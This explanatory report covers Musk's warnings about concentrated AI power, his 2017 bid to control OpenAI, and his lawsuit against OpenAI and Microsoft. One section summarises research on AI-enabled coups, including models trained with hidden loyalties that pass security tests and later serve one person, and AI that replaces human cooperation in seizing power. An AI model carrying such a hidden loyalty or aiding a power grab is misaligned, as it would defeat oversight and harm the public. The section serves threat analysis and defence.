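# Elon Musk's warnings about concentrated AI power and xAI's treatment of its own

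## What is at issue, and what does concentrated power over AI mean?

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Ortutay (2026), in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*, describes him as the world's richest man. For about a decade he has warned that a few companies are gathering dangerous power over artificial intelligence, and he has sued several of them. He also has his own AI company, xAI. His critics, and at one point a federal judge, have asked how that fits with his warnings.

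Musk co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million in its early years. Sam Altman now leads it, and Ortutay put its value at $852 billion in May 2026. Microsoft invested in OpenAI as early as 2019, and Musk later sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping OpenAI break its charitable promises, as Fortune (2026) reported after the verdict.

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, and Musk's earliest public fears about concentrated AI power were about that purchase and the people behind it. Apple makes the iPhone and runs the App Store, where iPhone owners get their apps. It is relevant here because it built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software.

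Musk founded xAI in March 2023, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued ‘Too Late’*. Its main product is the chatbot Grok. Musk bought the social network X, then called Twitter, in 2022. xAI merged with X in 2025 and with SpaceX in 2026, where it became a division called SpaceXAI.

The main events run as follows:

- **2015:** Musk argues with Google's co-founder Larry Page about the dangers of AI. He told the jury in 2026 that this quarrel was the reason OpenAI exists, Fortune (2026) reported from the courtroom. OpenAI launches the same year.
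- **February 2018:** Musk leaves OpenAI, citing a conflict with Tesla's own AI work. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, gives this date and also dates OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary to 2019.
- **March 2023:** Musk founds xAI.
- **2024:** Musk sues OpenAI.
- **February 2025:** A federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, hears Musk's request to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. She calls his claim of irreparable harm a "stretch" but says the case can go to trial, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).
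- **2025:** xAI merges with X, and the two sue Apple and OpenAI for shutting out competitors.
- **Early 2026:** SpaceX takes over xAI.
- **18 May 2026:** The court dismisses Musk's claims against OpenAI and Microsoft because he filed them too late. He says he will appeal.
- **June 2026:** SpaceX lists on the stock market.
- **July 2026:** Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets. Days later OpenAI asks a judge to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees for a trade secrets case of its own that the court had dismissed twice, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reported.
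- **September 2026:** Apple and SpaceXAI settle. The judge refuses to show OpenAI the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).
- **October 2026:** The boards of Tesla and SpaceX form committees to explore a merger, a step that Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, described.

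Musk objects to a few companies, and the people who run them, holding great power over AI, yet he directs an AI developer himself, which seems inconsistent. The developer sits inside a company where he has about 84% of the votes, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post on the merger talks. xAI's published safety frameworks do not list its own power, or his, among the risks. TechRadar reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked during the trial that it was "ironic" for him to build a company in the same field despite the dangers. These facts fit two readings. Musk may mind such power only when others have it, or he may think that somebody will build these systems whatever he does, and that one more strong competitor leaves every other one less dominant. The second reading is the counterweight argument, which has serious defenders. Musk is also not the only person open to the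 charge of inconsistency. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether either man would put safety ahead of money and control.

### Three meanings of concentration

People use "concentration of power" to mean at least three different things, and much of the quarrel between Musk and his opponents comes from switching between those meanings.

A firm has market power when it can raise prices or exclude rivals without losing its customers, because those customers have no alternative. To decide whether a firm has this power, a court defines a market (chatbots, say, or smartphones), then looks at the firm's share of it and at how easily a newcomer could enter.

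Personal control is one individual's ability to direct a powerful AI system without anyone able to overrule that person. The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, because whoever directs such a system could use it for almost any purpose. To assess personal control, an observer needs to know who holds the votes, who can dismiss whom, who can change a model's training, and whether anyone else would notice. Customers and prices are little help. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders did not think AGI could be under one person's control "no matter how good their intents are", as Ortutay reported. OpenAI's lawyers used that history against Musk, but the principle also applies to Altman.

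Political power through AI means using AI to gain or keep influence over a state or its public beyond normal checks. A president, a general or the owner of a social network might do this. It need not involve a company, though a company may supply the tools.

A hypothetical company, Halden Labs, shows how one person can control powerful AI even when her company has almost no market power. Halden has 3% of the world's paying chatbot users, and most of them would leave within a month if it doubled its prices. The founder owns 15 million of its 100 million shares, but each of her shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carry one. She therefore has 150 million of the 235 million votes, or about 64%, and picks every director. She can have engineers rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before users interact with it) at any time, and fire those who refuse.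 Halden also has an unreleased model that is better than anything it sells, and she could still run fifty thousand copies of it for any purpose she chose if customers left.

If a defence ministry then hired Halden to run its logistics, the firm's share of the chatbot market would still be 3%, but its founder would have a path to political power. A company with 70% of the market, whose chief executive answers to a board he cannot replace, would be a strong candidate for an antitrust suit but would give less reason to fear one-man rule.

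Musk's accusations fall under more than one of these headings. His early fear of Google was about AGI in too few hands. X and xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI is about market power. His suit against OpenAI and Microsoft was formally about a broken charitable promise, but it was closely tied to the question of who should control AGI. Evidence against a concern under one heading may not address the others. For example, xAI has fewer users than OpenAI, which counts against the idea that it dominates the chatbot market but has almost no bearing on Musk's personal control of xAI.

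### Why developers themselves count as a risk

Most public discussion of dangerous AI concerns criminals and terrorists who get hold of a model, or a model that escapes human control. Some researchers also worry about the people who build and command the systems. The fullest statement of this concern is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI.

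Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove an informal check on power, the need for other people's cooperation. A would-be dictator now needs soldiers to hold the airport and officials to keep the ministries running. Any of them may refuse, stall or talk to the press, and a plot that too few people join will fail. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a very small group, or one person, could seize power without that cooperation. They describe three ways this could happen, and they think established democracies are also at risk.

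**AI loyal to leaders.** A head of government or a military commander could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each replacement may appear to save money, and the systems may perform very well, but they would replace officers who would have refused unlawful orders. A chief executive could do the same on a smaller scale by replacing employees who might object or report wrongdoing.

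An AI system has a **hidden loyalty** if someone inside the project trains it to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve its users. One example in the paper is military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup once an army has deployed them. Developers are best placed to do this because they control the training. The danger grows as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, because a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on.

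**Exclusive access** means that a few people in a company or government have AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. Without having to corrupt the model, they can use it on a scale their opponents cannot match, until they are strong enough to take control.

The proposed remedies differ accordingly. AI projects would write and enforce rules against misuse by their own leaders, audit models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several parties. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

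This argument is about what advanced AI would make possible, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. Its strength depends on how much human cooperation AI replaces. If soldiers still hold the weapons and engineers can still read the logs, much of the old check on power remains. The argument is also weaker for a chatbot company than for one that supplies an army. It applies even to developers who sincerely believe in their own good intentions, because it requires only that someone in their position could act without others being able to stop them.

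The analysis also has mixed implications for Musk. Exclusive access arises when one group is far ahead, so a capable rival such as xAI plausibly reduces that danger. A rival reduces the other two dangers much less, since competition between five developers does not help anyone detect whether one of them has trained a hidden loyalty into its model. It may even add another set of leaders who could try to do so.

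### What antitrust law forbids and what it leaves alone

American antitrust law, which underlies some of Musk's claims, deals with the first kind of concentration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces part of it, describes three core statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws monopolization and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some such agreements, such as price-fixing among competitors, are so harmful that courts allow no justification for them. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition and restricts one person from making business decisions for competing companies. It also lets harmed private parties sue for triple damages and a court order to stop the conduct. The Federal Trade Commission Act, also of 1914, bans "unfair methods of competition", and only the FTC can bring cases under it.

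Neither being large nor having a monopoly is illegal in itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, which the department withdrew in 2009 but which is still useful for the rulings it quotes, sets out the Supreme Court's two-part test. A plaintiff must show that the defendant has monopoly power in a defined market, meaning substantial and lasting market power, and that it won or kept that power by improper means rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A firm without a monopoly can still be liable for attempting one, but only if it acted anticompetitively, specifically intended to monopolize, and had a dangerous probability of succeeding. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* says that the two federal enforcers likewise care about a firm's monopoly only so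 far as its actions may affect the market.

Rough competition is hard to distinguish from exclusion. In exclusive dealing, for example, a firm buys from, sells to or integrates the products of only one company. This can give both sides a reason to invest in a joint product, but it can also cause foreclosure, which means closing off so many customers or so much distribution that rivals cannot compete effectively. A rival's lost sales do not show which has happened, because the Supreme Court requires harm to competition itself, not just to a single competitor.

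These antitrust rules would barely apply to Halden Labs. It has 3% of the market, so it has no monopoly and no realistic prospect of one, and its founder's 64% of the votes is irrelevant to the test. The rule about shared decision-makers covers companies that compete with one another, so it would not by itself stop one person from running a rocket maker, a social network and an AI developer. If Musk won an antitrust case, the ruling could open a market to competition and still leave one man in charge of its most capable model. Nor would losing the case show that his fears about AGI were groundless.

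### What a safety framework is for

If antitrust law does not deal with personal control, a developer's own safety rules may. A developer's safety framework states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model evaluator METR, dates the first framework to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, including xAI's.

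Most of these frameworks are built around thresholds. The company first describes a route to disaster, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help. It then defines how capable a model would have to be to make that route realistic, tests its models against that level, and commits to stronger protections once a model reaches it. In the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, a model that can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat counts as "High", and OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development. Other common elements are security against theft of the model and conditions for halting a release. Companies write these commitments in advance to settle the standard before they have a finished product and a launch date to protect.

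These documents are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer (a builder of the most capable general-purpose models) to write, publish and comply with a framework. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter calls for signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify.

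Companies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some add large-scale manipulation or models that deceive their developers. METR lists the threats that each of the twelve frameworks covers, and no entry includes the developer's own leaders using a model to take or keep power. That includes xAI's entry, which lists malicious use and loss of control.

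## Why did Musk fear Google's lead, and how much control did he want over OpenAI?

By 2015 Musk thought Google was so far ahead in AI that nobody could act as a check on it, and he distrusted the people in charge there. He helped found OpenAI as a competitor. In 2017, when its founders decided that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, he wanted more than half the shares in a for-profit OpenAI and enough board seats to control it at the start. His co-founders turned him down, and he left in February 2018. In 2026 he testified that his control would soon have shrunk, while Altman testified that Musk meant to keep it. Emails from 2017 support part of each account.

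### Google, Larry Page and DeepMind

Musk traces his alarm to a private argument with Larry Page. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he told the jury that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk then recruited Ilya Sutskever, a prominent Google researcher, for OpenAI, and said that Page never spoke to him again. Musk was recalling the conversation eleven years later, while testifying in support of his own lawsuit.

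Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 gave a leading AI laboratory access to Google's profits and computers. The following figures come from emails that Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog made public, collected in the LessWrong post *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another Google laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models. DeepMind had rented 5,000 for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and OpenAI had 600 in total.

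Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, added financial estimates in January 2018. He put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million, not counting computing, and the net income of Google's parent company at about $20 billion. Google could have covered those expenses with little more than 1% of its profit, even if DeepMind earned nothing. These were competitors' estimates, but the gap was so wide that Google could easily have funded DeepMind even if they contained large errors.

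Musk was at least as worried about DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. In November 2015 he proposed naming the new laboratory "Freemind" because it suggested the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Three months later he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He did not say whether the "one mind" was Hassabis's or an AI's. In December 2018 he wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

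The released emails contain much less evidence about Hassabis's intentions than about Google's resources. In July 2018 Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, passed on a rumour that some DeepMind staff met without their phones because they feared Hassabis was spying on their messages. She had heard it from Altman, a competitor, and from another friend. An email from Hassabis himself reflects better on him. In January 2016 he warned Musk that publishing AI openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever largely agreed with it. He wrote that if AI abilities rose very suddenly, openness could help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build an unsafe system, so OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

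The harm Musk described was that one company would build AGI first and nobody could restrain it. Little of this concerns market power, and he did not complain that Google overcharged its customers or made exclusive deals. He came closest to such a complaint when he testified in 2026 that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" and no counterbalance, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A newcomer without those resources can hardly enter the field. His complaints about Page and Hassabis are about personal control, since Page's opinions about human survival would matter far less if other people could overrule him. The fear that Hassabis might set up an "AGI dictatorship" also concerns political power. Sutskever and Brockman attributed this fear to Musk and said they shared it.

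### OpenAI as a counterweight

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory whose technology a foundation would own. When it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, and the wealthy technology founders Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In October Altman suggested a safety board to act as a "second key" before anything dangerous was released, and Musk answered that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

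A rival could weaken Google's position simply by being good enough to compete. The founders also hoped that spreading the technology widely would make any single holder less dangerous. In March 2016, Brockman wrote in answers for a magazine, which he cleared with Musk, that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. This early form of the counterweight argument depends on the agents being roughly equal. A month later, Musk wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why the founders had created OpenAI.

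In court Musk described the plan more simply, saying that the opposite of Google would be an open-source nonprofit. But he had accepted in January 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, and he was never firmly committed to making it a nonprofit. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, although he also proposed a purely charitable structure that month. In December 2016 he wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might therefore have been "the wrong move", because people at OpenAI felt less urgency.

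### What Musk asked for in 2017

By the middle of 2017 the founders had learned that better results would take far more computing power. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible and guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. After a meeting in July, Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. In August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called it the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Nobody in these talks opposed a for-profit company in principle, but they argued about who would run it.

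On 28 August, Zilis sent Musk notes on the disagreement. Brockman and Sutskever would accept him having nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. They wondered whether there could be a way to overrule him if everyone else disagreed. They insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI and that power would be spread more widely after the first years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

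Musk was also holding back money. That month his adviser Jared Birchall told him he had delayed the usual $5 million quarterly donation, and Musk agreed that Birchall should keep delaying it, according to The Verge. Musk may have meant this as pressure, and he may also have been reluctant to fund a nonprofit that was about to change its form.

In September Birchall sent Musk a table of proposed shareholdings. It gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, and left the remaining 15.77% mainly for employees. Birchall described it as the table that Sutskever and Brockman were proposing, so Musk's majority was something that two of his co-founders had put on paper, though they did so under his pressure. A text message of 4 September between Zilis and Brockman described him as "fairly non-negotiable" on holding 50 to 60%. (OpenAI attributes that line to Zilis, while the compiler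 of the *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman.)

With one vote per share, a 51.20% stake outvotes all other shareholders combined, but only narrowly. If outside investors had bought new shares equal to 2.4% of the enlarged company and Musk had bought none, his stake would have fallen just below half. He would have remained the dominant owner for much longer. After outsiders had bought 20%, he would still have held about 41%, nearly five times the stake of any other co-founder, and he would have fallen to 25% only once they owned about 51%.

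Shares might not have mattered much, because Zilis understood that the board would hold all the power. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one for each of the other founders. On a board of six, Musk could have blocked any decision but not passed one alone. On 13 September, Musk asked for four seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and that he wanted a board of 12 people, or probably 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. The table below shows how much power his four seats would have given him as the board grew, assuming one vote per director and a simple majority for ordinary business.

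| Directors | Musk's seats | Co-founders' seats | Other seats | What Musk's four could do together | Votes needed to add a director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 (57%) | 3 | 0 | Pass or block anything ordinary | 6 |
| 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 | 1 | Block, but not pass | 7 |
| 12 | 4 (33%) | 3 | 5 | Neither, without allies | 11 |
| 16 | 4 (25%) | 3 | 9 | Neither, without allies | 15 |

The fourth seat gave Musk a majority instead of just a veto, but adding one more director would have left him with only a veto again. He told his co-founders that 25% influence was his "min comfort level" and that if all the others they had invited were truly against them, "we should probably lose". These statements are evidence that he had a smaller role in mind.

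But the last column shows a difficulty with his plan. The board could add or remove a particular director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block a change. Musk's four appointees could have rejected every candidate for the eighth seat and kept their majority for as long as he liked. The co-founders could also have blocked candidates, but they could not have enlarged the board on their own. The company was going to need a great deal of money, and new investors might have insisted on board seats in return. Still, Musk would have lost control only if he cooperated, and the plan set no date by which that had to happen.

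He also asked to be chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024). Sutskever and Brockman wrote in an email a week later that he had told them he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. On 15 September, Birchall followed Musk's instructions and registered a public benefit corporation for the new venture, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose.

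### The "AGI dictatorship" email

Sutskever and Brockman were about to make their final commitment when they changed their minds. On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts", saying they had been afraid to raise their concerns earlier.

They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They acknowledged that he had said he did not want this, but he had shown during the negotiation how important control was to him, and they worried that he might decide to keep it once the company was making real progress. Musk had apparently argued that they would always have the power to leave. They answered that this power would fade, because a company on its way to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. They shared Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, so they thought it was a bad idea to build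 a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose, especially when other structures were possible.

The argument works even if Musk was completely sincere in 2017. Sutskever and Brockman were asking what would stop him if he changed his mind, which is a concern about giving any one person control. Musk had made a similar point when he wrote that no one company or person should control AI. In Musk's defense, a new company competing with Google needed somebody who could decide quickly, he was the main source of money, and start-up founders normally have initial control. Sutskever and Brockman accepted much of this, since in August they had been ready to give him nearly full control for two or three years. But they had no guarantee about the years after that, when AGI might arrive.

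Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. An hour later he added that the earlier proposal was no longer an option. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

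### Tesla, and Musk's departure

Musk next tried to attach OpenAI to Tesla. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) dates his first attempts to the autumn of 2017, and Brockman's private notes from that November confirm that the founders were discussing the idea. Brockman wrote that they would most have liked a for-profit company of their own, but preferred the nonprofit to Tesla.

Karpathy made the fullest case for the merger on 31 January 2018. He told Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach Google's scale, and that continuing to publish its research might even help Google, which could copy any advance at once. He argued that Tesla already had the cars, the onboard computers and the supply chain. With OpenAI's help, it might complete a self-driving system in two or three years, sell many more vehicles, and use the revenue to pay for AI research at the necessary scale. Musk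 forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, writing that Tesla was the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of being a counterweight was small.

The emails about Tesla contain no share or board percentages. Under that plan, OpenAI would have become part of a company that Musk ran. Sutskever and Brockman had already seen a problem with this in September, when they expected Musk to use Tesla to buy the chip start-up Cerebras. Tesla had a duty to maximize its shareholders' returns, which was not OpenAI's mission. The Tesla plan's one clear advantage over the September plan was money. According to OpenAI, Musk offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars. But the plan was probably a weaker check on Musk's control, since it gave the co-founders no board seats.

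They declined, and Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018. He cited a conflict with Tesla's AI work, and that conflict was real. Around that time he texted Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI, and said he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. He also said OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he concentrated on Tesla's AI. In November he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to find the resources to be an effective counterweight to Google. He had decided to try through Tesla, which he said had "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

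This is good evidence that his fear of Google was sincere, because he was writing privately, years before any lawsuit, and had no obvious reason to pretend. But if he had only wanted Google to have more rivals, he would have had little reason to recruit from OpenAI, which he had just helped to build, unless he thought it was certain to fail. Musk did think so. In December 2018 he said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. He was wrong about the outcome, but OpenAI did need the billions, which it got from Microsoft.

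After that he worried about Microsoft as well. When it obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020, Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Altman replied privately that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft was the way to get them with the least compromise. In May 2023 Musk told Altman he was concerned that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". As with Google, his complaint was about who directs AGI and had little to do with prices or market share. The episode also complicates the counterweight argument, because OpenAI had to depend on Microsoft to compete with Google.

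In April 2026, Musk testified that AI must stay out of the hands of people who want to make money from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he later acknowledged xAI is a for-profit. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that, under questioning, he agreed that a for-profit structure "creates some safety risk" and that xAI has that risk too. He said he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit, which is a narrower complaint than the one he had made about Google.

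### The sworn accounts and the emails

Musk testified that his majority would have diluted quickly as more investors came in. He said he had needed to make sure that the company "would go in the right direction" and was providing most of the capital, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had promised to give up control after the early days but would not put that in a contract. "My belief is he wanted to have long-term control," Altman testified, according to Quartz. He said Musk did not trust other people with important decisions and had made it a rule to work only on ventures that he controlled. The court dismissed the case because Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose account of 2017 was right.

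Musk's account predates the trial. His email of 13 September 2017 describes a board on which his share would fall to a quarter, and even the co-founders who rejected the plan recorded his statement that he did not want to control the final AGI. Altman was describing Musk's private intentions, which no email can prove.

The emails fit Altman's account better on the question of a guarantee, however. Brockman and Sutskever had asked for an ironclad agreement, and Musk at first responded with irritation. Two weeks later he offered a path to a smaller role, but he could have blocked it. The emails don't show him refusing to sign a particular document, and he may never have done so, but his co-founders wanted a binding limit and he did not offer one.

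Altman testified that the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died. Bloomberg reported that Altman recalled him answering roughly that he had not given it much thought, but "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called this a "hair-raising" moment. Axios summarized the testimony as saying that Musk wanted control to pass to his children, which is stronger than the words Altman remembered. OpenAI had made a similar claim in January 2026, shortly before the trial, but it also rests on memory. Nobody appears to have produced a note or message from 2017 that records the remark. If Musk said it, it sounds like an offhand answer from someone who had not planned for succession. The co-founders would still have had reason to worry, because a controlling stake normally goes to the owner's heirs unless other arrangements are made.

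Musk recalled talk of himself and Altman as co-chairs, but when asked who would have been chief executive, he said "I don't recall." Sutskever and Brockman discussed that question in their email, including the reason Musk had given them for wanting the title.

Musk's claim that his co-founders backed out is better supported. He told the jury that they "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", and that Altman had first supported the plan and then turned the other two against it. OpenAI itself says that it came close to accepting his terms. In their email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had been ready to sweep the question of long-term control "under the rug while Sam stood his ground", which suggests that Altman did resist but does not show that he had supported the plan earlier. "Agreed" is also too strong, because they had not yet made a final commitment.

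Sutskever also testified, and said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). His account deserves some extra weight because he had also given damaging testimony against Altman and was not simply taking OpenAI's side.

### What the co-founders stood to gain

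Musk said the talks collapsed because the others wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves. There is some truth in this. In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk on control because they considered their equity good enough. But they also told him they would give up equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, to work with him. This suggests they cared about more than money, though such an offer is easy to make during a negotiation.

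Brockman's private notes are less flattering. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2017 he called this the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* recounts his testimony that no one person should have full and absolute control over OpenAI, a view he had held in 2017. By the time he testified, his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), so he stood to lose a great deal of money if Musk won.

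In November 2017 Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He worried that telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit would be "a lie" if they formed a for-profit three months later, and that taking the nonprofit from him to convert it would be "morally bankrupt". OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* and argued that Brockman was explaining why they should not make a promise they might break. The surrounding lines make that reading plausible, but they also show that he expected Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him.

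Altman was in line for 11.01% of the company in September 2017, and he too wanted to be chief executive. In the "Honest Thoughts" email, Sutskever and Brockman told him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They did not understand why the title mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Two days later, Altman told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in them and found their messages childish at times. In 2018 he told Musk that he expected to take no equity, and in 2026 he testified that his only stake was an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. His dispute with Musk was never only about money, as both had wanted to be chief executive, and Altman got the job.

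None of this invalidates the objection to Musk's plan. Brockman and Sutskever had asked in August for a rule that no single person could have absolute control of AGI, and that rule would have applied equally to Altman and Musk.

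## What did Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft allege, and what did the courts decide?

Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken a promise to remain a charity. He later brought xAI into the case and accused OpenAI and Microsoft of trying to monopolize AI. In May 2026 he lost the charity claims because he had waited too long to sue, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The judge had set most of the antitrust claims aside for a later phase, and they had not gone to trial.

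### From a broken promise to an antitrust case

Musk filed his first suit in a California state court on 29 February 2024. His lawyers wrote that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft and asked the court to hold the company to its founding agreement, according to Silicon Republic's *Musk names Microsoft as a defendant in amended OpenAI lawsuit*. He withdrew the suit in mid-2024 without giving a reason, then sued again in federal court on 5 August. He was the only plaintiff, and the *Complaint* (2024) opened with claims of fraud.

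On 14 November 2024 Musk greatly expanded the case with the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), which ran to 107 pages and made 26 claims, eight of them about competition. xAI joined as a plaintiff, as did Zilis, a former OpenAI director. The new defendants included Microsoft, Microsoft vice president Deannah Templeton, and Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist on Microsoft's board.

Musk needed xAI as a plaintiff for the competition claims because a private antitrust plaintiff has to show that a loss of competition harmed it. Musk had dealt with OpenAI as a donor and director, while xAI sold a rival chatbot and sought money from the same investors. But xAI's presence also let OpenAI's lawyers describe the whole case as an attack on a competitor. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury in 2026, "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor" (TIME, 2026).

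The complaint also included Musk's older fear about AGI. His lawyers wrote that no reasonable person could believe OpenAI was still working "to avoid the undue concentration of powerful AI technology". They said Musk had made a contract with OpenAI through years of emails, and they listed this aim among its terms. They also pointed to a clause that excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. OpenAI's board would decide when a model had reached that level. Directors friendly to Altman and Microsoft would therefore, they argued, have "every reason to delay" saying so, because Microsoft would lose access to whatever came next.

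That argument is about who would control AGI. The antitrust claims had to be about a market, which the lawyers defined as generative AI models and platforms sold worldwide, except in countries such as China that restrict the internet.

### Investors, directors and a 69% share

The first theory concerned OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, which raised $6.6 billion and had far more interested investors than it had room for. Musk and xAI alleged that Altman let investors in only if they agreed not to fund competitors, and that he mentioned xAI by name. They relied on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had asked investors to avoid rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) calls the alleged condition the "Fund No Competitors" edict.

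The alleged conduct could do real damage because training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and few investors can supply that much. A developer that got exclusive commitments from enough of them could deprive its rivals of funding before any customer had compared their products. Most foreclosure cases concern rivals' access to customers or distribution, but this one would concern their access to capital.

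The lawyers argued that the condition was a group boycott, in which competitors join forces to cut a rival off from something it needs. Courts treat a true group boycott as illegal without asking how it affected the market. That rule requires an agreement between competitors at the same level, either between OpenAI and Microsoft or among the investors. If OpenAI made the demand of each investor separately, a court would have to weigh the harm to competition against any business reason for the demand, which is a much harder case for a plaintiff to win.

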